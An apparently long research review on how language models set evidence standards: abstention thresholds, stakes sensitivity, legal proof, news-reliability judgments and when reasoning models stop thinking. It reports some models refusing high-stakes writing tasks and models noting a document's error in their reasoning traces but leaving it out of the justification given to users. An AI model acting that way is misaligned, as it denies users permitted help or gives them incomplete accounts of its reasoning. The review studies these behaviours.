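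The way that test stated the rule probably isn't the main explanation, even though a penalty requires a calculation and a threshold doesn't. Kalai and colleagues ran a small check in which they stated penalties instead of abstention rewards, and their four models scored about the same. Moon's checkpoints abstained 24% of the time at the 75% threshold with stated penalties, against 20% with the usual wording.

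The task may matter more. SimpleQA and PopQA test recall of facts, while Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA often require a long solution. A model may be less likely to withhold an answer after writing out a solution. This is a guess, which could be tested by giving the same models both kinds of question with identically worded instructions.

Size, or something that comes with it, seems to explain why Moon's checkpoints did not follow a rule that the four frontier models partly followed. Both studies used the same wording and short factual questions. Moon also ran the final checkpoints on a version of SimpleQA, and none of them abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%. The frontier models are larger, but they also had different training, and all four are reasoning models, which could use their reasoning traces to compare their confidence with the threshold.

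Moon's study offers weaker evidence that larger models follow a stated threshold better. In three model families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the probability was given. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on that test, over ten times the average of the small checkpoints. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed its abstention rate on real questions by only 3.4 points. Evidently, a model that can compare two numbers in a prompt may not do so when one of them is its own confidence.

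Larger models can also respond to the threshold but still apply it badly. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of questions even when the threshold was only 10%.

The most plausible reading is that the strongest models of early 2026 responded partly to a stated threshold. They adjusted in the right direction, but not enough to gain from answering when the threshold was strict. This might have changed in later models, particularly if developers have started to train on stated scoring rules.

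### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon tried such training on OLMo 3 7B, using 2,276 trivia questions. For each question, Moon estimated the probability that the model's answer was right. Some training examples included a threshold of 50% or 90% and showed the answer if the estimate was above the threshold and an abstention otherwise. Other examples, with no threshold or a threshold of zero, always showed an answer.

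If the model had learned the rule, it should have applied it to thresholds it hadn't seen. It answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50%, which it had seen, but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. It answered 4% at 60%, 1% at 75% and 0% at 90%. The model may have failed partly because only 3.3% of the examples at 90% showed an answer, so it could do well on them by always abstaining.

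Training at four thresholds (30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) worked better. Coverage fell steadily, from 64% at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and almost no decisions failed the monotonicity check. At the unseen thresholds of 40% and 60%, the model scored higher than it would have by always abstaining. But its decisions at unseen thresholds matched the rule for a neighbouring threshold from training at least as well as the rule for the threshold it was given. This was a single training run with 1.5 times as many examples, so the extra examples may have helped as much as the extra thresholds.

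Both versions failed when the prompt asked for a short answer. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the first version's coverage at 75% from 1% to at least 93%, and the second version's to 93%. A hospital could hardly rely on either version if its staff might ask for short answers.

The first version also chose which questions to decline no better than a policy based on how often other models answered them correctly. It had probably learned which questions are hard in general. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same training led to a positive score at the unseen threshold of 75%, and this model seemed to use something specific to its own knowledge. This was again a single run.

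Other attempts that Moon cites had similar trouble. One group used reinforcement learning to train a model with the threshold in the prompt, but the model's decisions didn't change with the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a single model trained with varying penalties responded weakly to them, while separate models trained for one penalty each did well. Training a model to follow one fixed standard seems easier than training it to follow whichever standard the prompt states.

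### Leaving the comparison to a program

The alternative is an external threshold, a rule outside the model that accepts or discards its answer. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it in a new chat whether the answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "True". These probabilities can be far from how often the answers are actually right, so Moon adjusted them using questions with known answers. A program then submitted an answer only if its adjusted probability was above the threshold.

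Coverage can't rise with the threshold under this arrangement, because the program applies the rule exactly. Averaged over the 12 checkpoints, the results were:

| Threshold | Answered with the "I abstain" line | Of these, right | Answered with the external threshold | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

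At 50%, the external threshold was clearly better, mostly because it led to answers on many more questions worth answering. At 75%, the difference in score was too small to be sure of. At 90%, the models given the line kept answering about as often as before, but only 81% of their answers were right, so they lost slightly more than they gained.

For the table, Moon adjusted the probabilities using questions from the same two sources as the test, TriviaQA and PopQA. When the program was adjusted on TriviaQA alone and tested on PopQA, it answered 29% of the questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than if it had always abstained. PopQA includes many obscure subjects, so confidence that was justified on TriviaQA was probably too high there. When the program was adjusted on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, it was overcautious, which did less harm, and at the 50% threshold it still beat the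 line.

The program can guarantee that a stricter threshold never leads to more answers, but not that the answers meet the threshold. Whether they do depends on adjusting the program with enough questions that have known answers and resemble the ones people will ask. For OLMo 3 at a 75% threshold, a program adjusted with 100 such questions scored worse than always abstaining, while one adjusted with 200 scored better.

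## Do models choose a fitting standard when none is stated?

People who ask a model about a child's dose rarely state a threshold or a penalty for wrong answers. They expect the model to recognize that this answer needs more support than a pub quiz answer, and recognizing this is the first of the nurse's four tasks. A direct test would give a model the same evidence twice, change only the stakes, and measure how much support the model requires before answering. There is much less evidence of this kind than about stated thresholds, and most of it measures something related to the standard rather than the standard itself.

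### The same error in a blog and a leaflet

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, came closest to a direct test. In their scenario, a user asks a model for a piece of writing based on a document, unaware that the document contains an error. They examined whether the model would warn the user, and whether it would do so more often when more was at stake.

The researchers started with 150 exam questions in health, psychology and economics, and kept 86 that each of the five models they tested could answer correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote documents supporting a plausible wrong answer, in styles ranging from a social-media post to a scientific article. The researchers then paired each document with a low-stakes request, such as help updating a personal blog, and a high-stakes one, such as help drafting an official leaflet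 that readers would trust and act on. The model's knowledge and the false document were the same in both cases.

Luo and colleagues expected a risk-sensitive model to attempt fewer high-stakes tasks and to flag the error more often. They expected the same shift from economics to health, and from a casual post to an encyclopedia article. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B moved in the expected direction most consistently, but none of the five models did so in every comparison. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models did. GPT-5.4 usually did the task, and when it did, it corrected the error more often than any other model.

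The implied stakes seem to affect what some models do. But a refusal is a poor measure of how much evidence a model requires, because training may have made the model likely to refuse official health material whatever the document contains. The researchers also made documents that support the right answer, which can be used to check this. A model with a stricter standard of evidence should refuse mainly when the document is false, whereas a general tendency to refuse health material should lead to refusals with both kinds of document.

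Flagging is a better measure, but a warning takes only a sentence, so a careful model might flag every error, whether it is in a blog or a leaflet. That model would show no sensitivity to stakes, but this wouldn't be a fault. The models were far from flagging every error in a simpler multiple-choice version of the test, where they flagged the conflict in about a third of their responses. Gemini and the two open-weight models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning traces but left it out of the justification they gave the user.

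Luo and colleagues' expectation about document style is more doubtful. They want models to be more cautious when an error appears in a more credible format. But an encyclopedia article is usually better evidence than a social-media post, so a model that trusts it more might be weighing the evidence sensibly.

Stakes can also change a model's behaviour when they shouldn't. In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) gave 12 models dilemmas about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. In one experiment, they raised or lowered the stakes but kept each case on the same side of the relevant professional rule, so the right action stayed the same. The models' average score for following the rule, which gave half credit for hedged answers, still differed by 10.3 points between high and low stakes. Naming the profession made little difference.

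One explanation is that some models treat the stakes as a reason to break a rule that makes no exception for them. The failures were severe but confined to particular cases, so models probably don't do this generally. The experiment also concerns rules of conduct, so although it shows that models can respond to stakes nobody told them to consider, it doesn't show that they would ask for more evidence before believing something.

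### Proof in court

Court cases are a natural test of whether a model chooses a fitting standard, because civil and criminal courts apply different standards to the same facts. If it is 70% likely that a man took his employer's money, a civil court should generally order him to repay it, but a criminal court shouldn't convict him. A model that chose fitting standards would reach both conclusions without being reminded what each court requires. The studies below all concern criminal cases, so they don't allow that comparison, but they do show what is needed to interpret a cautious verdict.

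NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes an experiment led by the psychologist Pekka Santtila, in which GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models were more consistent than human jurors and had a higher threshold for a guilty verdict. According to *Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (2025), the study repeated an earlier experiment with human jurors that varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations, and the delay in reporting.

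Fewer guilty verdicts can result from a stricter standard or from more doubt about the evidence. A juror who needs 95% certainty and thinks guilt is 90% likely will acquit. So will a juror with a looser standard of 80% who finds the witness less convincing and thinks guilt is 70% likely. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to record each juror's probability of guilt as well as the verdict, and check whether jurors who give the same probability reach different verdicts.

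Models can discuss standards of proof. In UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial*, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok considered whether a teenager had helped with a robbery. ChatGPT first leaned towards conviction but changed its position after discussion with the other two, and all three acquitted because they found too little proof. Claude explicitly cited reasonable doubt. A careful juror might well have said the same things, but a single trial can't show whether stronger evidence would have led the models to convict.

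Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, made 11,478 pairs of cases covering 261 Chinese criminal charges. The cases in each pair are nearly identical but differ in one decisive condition, so the facts establish the charge in only one. Models can return a guilty verdict in both, which the researchers call guilty bias. They worked with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B.

These pairs mostly test whether a model detects a change in what happened. A second set of cases varies how much support the charge has, using complete files, shortened files that still support the charge, files that lack the decisive support, and bare accusations. The shortened files that still support the charge serve as controls, like those in the hospital example.

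Wang and colleagues warn that a model can also make fewer wrongful convictions by becoming less willing to convict anybody. This general reluctance doesn't depend on the evidence, though it may look like respect for reasonable doubt. They saw a version of it in Qwen3-8B, where changes to the model's internal activity that were strong enough to reverse an unsupported guilty verdict also weakened the justified guilty verdict in the matching case. They designed their method, which edits the model's weights, to limit that damage.

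The models in the previous section could leave a question undecided, but Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a court can't do this with a case. If the evidence falls short, the party with the burden of proof loses. That is the prosecution in a criminal trial and usually the party who made the unproven claim in a civil case. Linna and Linna argue that applying such a rule requires a decision-maker to assess its own certainty, which they think language models do badly. A model would therefore have to recognize that the evidence is insufficient and also know what follows from that in the court concerned.

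### Which criteria does a model pick?

A standard also specifies what kind of evidence counts. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, studied this with news websites. They first gave the homepages of 2,286 English-language outlets to six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. They asked whether each outlet was reliable but didn't define the word, so the models had to supply a definition.

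The models' ratings often agreed with those of NewsGuard, a company whose experts rate news sites by explicit rules. Depending on the model, they rated 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable as unreliable too. They agreed less often on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rated about a third of these unreliable. A second set of expert ratings, from Media Bias/Fact Check, included a middle category. The same two models rated about three-quarters of the outlets in that category unreliable, while Gemini split them more evenly. Without a definition of reliability, the models seem to have used different thresholds.

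Loru and colleagues then compared how people and one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose criteria for judging a site's reliability. The model ran as a group of agents. Given only a site's address, the first agent chose five criteria from a list of six and ranked them. Other agents downloaded the homepage and up to two articles, and five more each scored the site on one criterion from 1 to 5. A final agent then decided whether the site was reliable. Fifty Italian adults with no training in judging sources followed much the same steps. Each rated six Italian news sites, and the researchers could compare people and agents on 27 sites.

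| | Gemini agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Usual first criterion | Factual accuracy | Factual accuracy |
| Whether the site names its owners and funders | Consistently in the top three | Rarely chosen, often last |
| Manipulative language and professional writing | Lower priority | Higher priority |
| Agreement with NewsGuard | Caught every unreliable site, but rejected many reliable ones | Almost none |

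The agents also rejected 77% of the sites that people had rated reliable.

Loru and colleagues infer that models rely on associations between words and on statistical patterns from training, whereas people use deliberate judgment. They suggest this in their abstract but state it as fact in their conclusions. Their three main pieces of evidence differ in strength.

The difference in criteria is the weakest evidence that the agents had none. Loru and colleagues acknowledge that professional fact-checkers also look into who owns a site, so in that respect the agents' list was more expert than the people's. Using different criteria from these 50 people doesn't mean having none, since fact-checkers differ from them too. On factual accuracy, the agents and the people made the same choice, so the rankings can't show whether the researchers are right to attribute it to deliberation in people and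 to word patterns in the model.

The second piece of evidence is the keywords that the six models gave to explain their ratings. The models repeatedly used words such as "misinformation" and "conspiracy" for unreliable outlets, and words about neutrality and transparency for reliable ones. A model could produce this pattern by matching words, but also by looking for conspiracy theories and reporting that it found them.

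The third is much stronger. When Gemini 1.5 Flash received only an outlet's web address, its score fell from 0.86 to 0.78. The score combines misses and false alarms, and 1 means perfect agreement with the experts. GPT-4o mini's score fell only from 0.79 to 0.77, so the homepage contributed very little to its ratings. The models must have relied largely on what they had learned about the outlets, or perhaps on clues in the outlets' names.

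A person who has read a newspaper for years can also rate it without opening today's edition, and its reputation is some evidence of its reliability. But reputation doesn't help with a new outlet, or with one whose new owner has fired the reporters. An experimenter could put an unreliable site's articles under a respected name and see whether the model's rating follows the name or the content. A model that followed the name would still be using a standard, but a poor one for judging the articles it was given.

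None of this shows whether the agents' criteria were fitting. The first agent's ranking stayed much the same when the researchers varied the randomness of its output, and seeing the site's address doesn't appear to have affected it. A fixed list may be right for a single kind of task. To show that a model fits its criteria to the case, researchers would have to give it different tasks, such as judging a medical advice site and a football blog, and check whether it gives ownership or accuracy more weight for one than the other. Choosing five criteria from a list of six also doesn't determine how well a site must score on them. The agents may have rejected so many sites because they gave low scores, or because the final agent required high ones.

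A first-person account in Scientific American of a similar experiment with headlines makes the stronger claim that models can't consider whether a story fits into a plausible chain of events. Evidence that models justify their ratings differently from people doesn't show that they can't do this.

### More proof for one side

A standard of evidence can suit each case alone and still be unfair across cases. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses the term "asymmetric skepticism" for demanding rigour and caveats for claims that support one narrative while accepting opposing claims at face value.

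The news ratings contain a possible example. Loru and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 40 outlets for each combination of political leaning and reliability. Among outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers think this happens because extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so legitimate right-leaning journalism that shares some of the vocabulary looks suspect. They don't conclude that the models have partisan preferences.

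A model may treat two sides unequally because it misjudges the evidence, even if it applies the same standard to both. Suppose a model states as fact any claim it rates above 70%, and it rates two equally well-supported claims, one from each side, at 80% and 60%. It treats the second claim unfairly because its estimate is wrong. Another model might rate both claims at 80% but state one as fact and add caveats to the other. Only this second model has a double standard, and better calibration would help the first model but not the second.

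A model's standard might also shift with the user's opinion or with a persona assigned in the prompt. Luo and colleagues describe two experiments that come close to testing this. Fanous and colleagues measured how often models revised an answer after a user argued against it. Zhou and colleagues inserted false medical claims and found that the models' susceptibility depended on how the researchers framed the source, for example as an official guideline or as a person's own statement.

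Neither result would isolate the model's standard of evidence. An official guideline is better evidence than a stranger's word, so some difference is appropriate. A model that drops a claim when a user objects may have lowered its standard, treated the objection as new evidence, or agreed because training rewarded agreement. A cleaner test would give the model the same evidence in conversations with two users, one who hopes a claim is true and one who hopes it is false. In each conversation, the experimenter would ask what further evidence would settle the matter. If the model's answer was two more trials for the user who hopes the claim is false and none for the user who hopes it is true, the model would be applying a double standard.

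### Where do the defaults come from?

When no standard is stated, a model follows a default it learned in training. Pre-training texts reflect the habits of many fields. Reports of medical trials usually give the number of patients, while people arguing about football usually don't give sample sizes. A model that predicts such texts well will tend to write differently about each subject, whether or not it understands why doctors need to be more careful.

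Developers also give models written principles. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe Anthropic's constitutional approach as guiding a model by high-level principles, without trying to specify the right action for every situation. The model must then work out what the principles require in each case. In their example, medical guidance lets a doctor withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient, while a lawyer owes honesty to the court first and the client second. Similarly, a principle of honesty forbids a model to claim more certainty than it has, but it doesn't determine whether one trial with 40 patients is enough to support a recommended dose.

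When a prompt states no standard of evidence, a model can apply one it learned from training on graders' preferences, though that standard doesn't always fit. A grader can see whether an answer about a drug includes a warning, but may be unable to check whether the evidence called for one. If graders like caution in medical answers, training will reward warnings even on well-supported claims. Training will also reward direct answers to quiz questions if graders prefer them, even when the model is guessing.

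*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of expressed uncertainty. One ties a claim to identifiable evidence, as in "the trial had only 40 patients". The other, "performed hesitancy", sounds uncertain without any such basis, as in "this is a complex issue with many factors". A grader in a hurry might reward either kind.

Models can also recommend the right action without giving the right reason. In the main experiment by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, the models' recommended actions scored 95.9% on average for matching the professional rule, but only 25.6% to 76.9% of answers, depending on the model, justified the action by the correct professional framework. A test of explanations alone would therefore miss many cases in which a model did what the standard requires.

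### Chosen, inherited or displayed?

A model merely displays a standard if it writes about caution and then decides as it would have anyway. It has an inherited standard if its decisions follow a habit from training, such as being strict about anything medical. It chooses a standard if it uses the consequences to work out how much support the particular answer needs.

An experiment could test whether a model takes its standard from the setting or from the consequences by using cases where the two suggest different standards. In each case, the model has records that make one answer 93% likely, and leaving the question open neither gains nor loses anything. In a hospital, the model has to identify the paint on a corridor wall. A right answer saves £5 and a wrong one wastes a £20 tin, so the threshold for answering is 80%. At a quiz, a right answer wins £1,000 for a charity and a wrong one loses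 it £49,000, so the threshold is 98%. The experiment would also include two ordinary cases, a friendly quiz and a drug dose. The prompt would describe the consequences but never mention a threshold.

| Case | Threshold | Displayed standard | Inherited standard | Chosen standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly quiz | 80% | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Charity quiz | 98% | Answers | Answers | Leaves it open |
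| Hospital paint | 80% | Answers with a warning | Leaves it open | Answers |
| Hospital dose | 98% | Answers with a warning | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |

The examples of the friendly quiz and the dose don't show whether a model chose its standard or inherited it. The blogs and leaflets used by Luo and colleagues have the same limitation. Official leaflets usually do matter more than personal blogs, so a model that had only learned to be careful with leaflets would pass.

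An inherited standard can be a good one. The nurse probably learned at college that doses need a second check, and she is right to follow that habit on most days. It fails only when a case is unlike those she trained on. A model that could work out the threshold for the charity quiz would also have acquired that ability in training, so "chosen" here means that its decisions depend on the case, even though training shaped them. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its subtitle, that systems built by optimisation cannot respond to norms at all.

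The results with stated penalties give some reason to expect failures on the charity quiz. Ten models barely changed how often they abstained when the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 points to 100. Those models would probably answer as readily in the charity quiz as in the friendly one, unless a description of the charity's potential loss affects them more than a points penalty does.

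## Do reasoning models stop thinking at the right point?

A reasoning model writes a trace before it answers, so it can also go wrong by thinking for too long or not long enough.

### How a trace ends

Most traces end when the model produces the end-of-thinking marker, much as an answer ends with its end token. But *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports that QwQ-32B sometimes kept reasoning after the marker and then produced it again.

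A length limit can also end the trace. In a method called budget forcing, a program counts the tokens and, when the count reaches a maximum, inserts the marker and the words "Final Answer:". The model must then answer from what it has written so far. The program can enforce a minimum too, by blocking the marker and adding a word such as "Wait", which makes the model continue.

Finally, an outside rule can check the trace as it grows and end it when some condition holds. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, built an early system of this kind. One language model selected statements from a text and another drew an inference from them. After each inference, a third model, the halter, answered the question "Do you know the answer?" If it answered "No", the system took another step, or returned "Unknown" if it had reached its step limit. They trained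 the halter on worked proofs, in which the correct reply was "No" after every step but the last. On school science questions, 78.1% of the system's answers were right overall. Excluding questions marked "Unknown", between 83.7% and 87.5% were right, depending on the version of the task.

The halter, the component that decides when to stop reasoning, separately judges whether the evidence is sufficient. In today's reasoning models, the same network writes the reasoning trace and ends it, and any such judgment is hidden in that network's computation.

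### What training and effort settings control

Reward training affects the length of traces even without an explicit stopping rule. Suppose a model gets one point for a right answer, and another 1,000 tokens would raise its chance of being right from 90.0% to 90.1%. Training then favours writing them, however long the user has to wait. If the model also lost 0.001 points for every 100 tokens, the extra tokens would add 0.001 points on average but incur a penalty of 0.010, so training would favour stopping. This penalty is a crude way to account for the time spent thinking, much like the treatment of delay in Russell and Wefald's value of computation.

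Researchers can also train a model to follow a stated length. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares ways to shorten traces, including one called L1. In its L1 training, the instruction "Think for N tokens" came before each problem, with N chosen at random between 100 and 2,048. Without such training, a written limit may not work. Yang and colleagues put a token count in Qwen3-14B's prompt to shorten its traces, but on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school maths competition, the model averaged 11,573 tokens, more than the 10,859 with no limit.

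Some developers offer an effort setting, such as "reasoning effort" for OpenAI's o1, that lets users ask for more or less thinking. Users who run an open model can set an exact cap. Neither control sets how sure the model must be before it answers. A parent who chooses high effort when asking about a child's dose will probably get a longer trace, but not one that continues until the model is 99% sure of the dose. A cap is like deciding beforehand to toss a coin 19 times, whereas Wald's test continues until one side has a large enough lead.

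### Thinking past a right answer

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to overthinking, in which a model does far more computation on a simple problem than the small benefit justifies. Reasoning models wrote much more than ordinary models when asked to add 2 and 3.

Researchers test how much of a reasoning trace is necessary by cutting it off at different points and making the model answer. Yang and colleagues found that, for about 75% of the questions in their sample, the model answered correctly when stopped at some early point. For 36.7%, such a point came in the first half of the trace.

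Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, did this on a much larger scale. They gave six open models 963 questions in maths, science and programming, and collected 16 traces per question from each model. They cut each trace about every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. They looked for the earliest cut with the highest share of right answers. On average, 64.3% of the thinking came after that cut, and accuracy was 9 percentage points lower at the end of the trace than at the cut.

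A larger share of thinking after accuracy peaked didn't mean a larger drop in accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, 79% of the thinking came after the peak, but accuracy fell by less than 2 points. On GPQA's science questions, 61% came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

The real loss is probably smaller than these figures because the peak is partly luck. If a model had a 50% chance of answering correctly from every cut in a trace, further thinking would neither help nor harm. But with 30 cuts and 16 answers at each, the best cut would still have about 12 right answers on average, or 75%, so thinking to the end would seem to lose 25 points. Luck plays no part when the model is always right, which may explain some of the difference between MATH-500 and GPQA.

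*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which leaves a right answer unchanged, from harmful overthinking, which replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Qwen3 finished with the right answer on 55.8% of GPQA questions, but would have given the right answer on 77.9% if stopped at the right point in its reasoning. On AIME 2025, the figures were 58.3% and 91.7%, though these come from at most 30 questions.

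They also studied questions about pictures. In one example, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then described a gap that wasn't there and changed its answer to five. In an automated classification of 4,842 harmful traces, misread pictures and faulty logic caused far more of these reversals than arithmetic slips did.

But only someone who already knows the answer can stop a trace the first time it is right. A model that guessed afresh among four options ten times would be right at least once in 94% of cases, so being right at some point on a multiple-choice test like GPQA isn't very impressive. Caldarella and colleagues reply that, among solved questions, harmful overthinking was more common when models had to write their own answer (24%) than when they chose from a list (11%). Pure guessing would produce the opposite pattern. Lucky guesses are also unlikely on AIME, where an answer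 can be any whole number up to 999. The models evidently lose some answers they had good grounds for, but the gap between 55.8% and 77.9% overstates how many.

These measurements come mostly from open models, because researchers need to cut a reasoning trace short and restart it, which developers of closed models rarely allow. The leading models of late 2026 may be better or worse at stopping than the models tested.

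### Leaving a promising approach too soon

Models can also give up on an idea too early, which researchers call underthinking. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that reasoning models working on hard maths problems often changed approach, typically with a word such as "alternatively", and did so more when their final answer was wrong. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), wrong answers in that study used 225% more tokens and contained 418% more changes of approach. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found that hasty changes were more common on harder problems and in wrong answers.

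A trace can therefore be too long overall even though the model drops each idea too soon. Similarly, a nurse might start to work out a dose by weight, switch to a table based on age, then look for an old prescription, without finishing any of these. She would take longer than a colleague who did one calculation properly.

However, a difficult problem could cause both the switching and the wrong answer. A stronger test of underthinking would be to make a model continue an approach it had dropped and see whether it reached the right answer.

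The same model could make both errors. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that write disproportionately long traces for simple problems and reason too little about complex ones.

### Questions with a missing premise

A question without enough information is a clearer test of whether a model stops at the right point, because more thinking can't supply what is missing. A good reasoner should reread the question, confirm that something is missing, and stop.

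Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, asked DeepSeek-R1 "What is the value of a?" with no other information. It thought for thousands of tokens and answered 2. They also removed one necessary number from each of 582 school maths problems and compared responses with those to the complete versions:

| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Traces that express doubt, number missing | Abstains, number missing |
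|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 95.5% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 83.3% | 24.6% |
| s1.1-32B | 1,896 | 5,024 | 100% | 16.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | – | 46.9% |

By the second step, DeepSeek-R1 had usually expressed doubt about whether the problem was solvable. It then kept rereading the question, guessing what the user meant and doubting its guesses, in traces that averaged 54 steps.

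The model expressed this kind of doubt much less often about complete problems. Words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" appeared about four times as often per token when a number was missing. So the traces contain some information about whether the evidence is sufficient, but the models mostly don't stop or abstain because of it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concluded that reasoning models internally understand whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it isn't.

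Some persistence may be reasonable when a problem seems to lack a premise. Suppose that one training problem in 1,000 lacks a premise, and that a model misreads one complete problem in 100 as incomplete. Then about ten out of eleven of the problems it flags are actually complete, so it should recheck a problem before giving up, though rechecking a short maths problem shouldn't take 50 steps.

Fan and colleagues suspect that the habit begins with reward training that sets too few limits on length, and spreads when other models learn from the resulting traces. They tested whether it spreads this way by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. Its responses became longer, especially when a premise was missing, and it abstained less often. This shows that a model can learn the habit by imitation, but not that reward training created it.

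*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about training. It tests 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer.

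Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even on maths and science questions. The researchers also tested Tulu 3 after each stage of its post-training. The earlier stages mostly raised abstention, except on questions that lacked context, but the final stage, which rewarded checkable answers, lowered it.

When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the cap on s1.1's thinking from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model answered more questions correctly but abstained no more often, or less often, on unanswerable ones. Raising o1's effort setting had mixed results. The 4,096-token cap probably cut many of s1.1's traces short, since its responses averaged 5,024 tokens when Fan and colleagues removed a number from problems. But it abstained on only 16% of those problems, so the cap can't be the main reason it failed to abstain.

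A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model without making them abstain on many more answerable questions. So the reasoning models could still abstain, but they did it too rarely unless told when to.

### Stopping when a trial answer looks confident

If models don't stop reasoning at the right point, a program might stop them. Guan and colleagues calculated that the six models could match their usual accuracy with 14.2% of the thinking tokens if each trace stopped at its best point. The models would need 35.0% with the best cap for each question, because traces for the same question peak at different points, and 71.4% with the best choice between full thinking and none. These figures rely on hindsight, and the three published methods that Guan and colleagues tested did worse than the best possible version of each.

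Yang and colleagues' method, called DEER, stops when the model seems confident in a trial answer:

1. A program watches for a word such as "Wait", which often marks a move to a new stretch of thinking.
2. The program replaces that word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
3. At each position in the trial answer, the program takes the probability of the most likely token. It multiplies these probabilities and takes the nth root, where n is the number of tokens.
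4. If the result is above 0.95, the program ends the trace and the model writes its conclusion. Otherwise, the program removes the trial answer and the model continues its trace.

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, the confidence is (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90)^(1/3), or about 0.956, so the model stops.

Passing this threshold does not mean that an answer has a 95% chance of being right. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.96, would pass with a confidence of 0.96, although the model gives the whole sequence a probability of only 0.66. The model's probabilities may also differ greatly from how often it is right.

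Still, on ten sets of maths, science and programming problems, DEER shortened traces by 19% to 80% on average across 11 models and raised accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0%. This is better evidence of harmful overthinking than a stop chosen in hindsight, because DEER has no access to the right answers. Part of the accuracy gain probably comes from avoiding the length limit, since DEER helped accuracy most when the limit was tight. In one of the paper's examples, a model without DEER found the right answer at its first step, then kept rechecking it and never gave a final answer.

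The results also depend on the model and the questions. With DEER, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.7% on AIME 2024 but fell from 60.1% to 57.6% on GPQA. Lowering the threshold too far reduced accuracy sharply and saved few extra tokens.

*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) explains that Qwen3 models tend to be too confident in their trial answers, so DEER also required them to produce the end-of-thinking marker after the answer. Using the marker alone gave higher accuracy on MATH-500 than using confidence alone. This suggests that a model may have useful information about when to stop but not use it until a program makes it try an answer.

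### Stopping when doubts pile up

DEER suits questions that have answers. If a question is missing a premise it needs, a model might invent one and become confident in its answer. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses expressions of doubt to decide when to stop.

To build a list of phrases that express doubt, the researchers collected 800 pairs of traces that four models had written for complete and incomplete maths problems. A classifier found the phrases that best separated the two kinds, and they kept 102 that clearly expressed a relevant doubt, such as "impossible to determine". They then measured how often a given model uses these phrases on complete problems. This step requires no incomplete problems, which is useful because developers can't predict every way users will leave something out.

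One of their two rules, Renewal, stops a trace if the phrases come much faster than usual. If the average gap between phrases is μ tokens, with a standard deviation of σ, a normal trace of t tokens should contain about t/μ phrases. With N phrases so far, the program calculates

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³).

Suppose μ and σ are both 250. After 1,000 tokens, we expect 4 phrases with a standard deviation of 2, so 10 phrases give a Z of 3. If the program checks eight times and may wrongly stop about 5% of complete problems, the limit for Z is about 2.5, so the program stops the trace. The 5% is approximate because the calculation treats the gaps and the repeated checks as independent, which they aren't.

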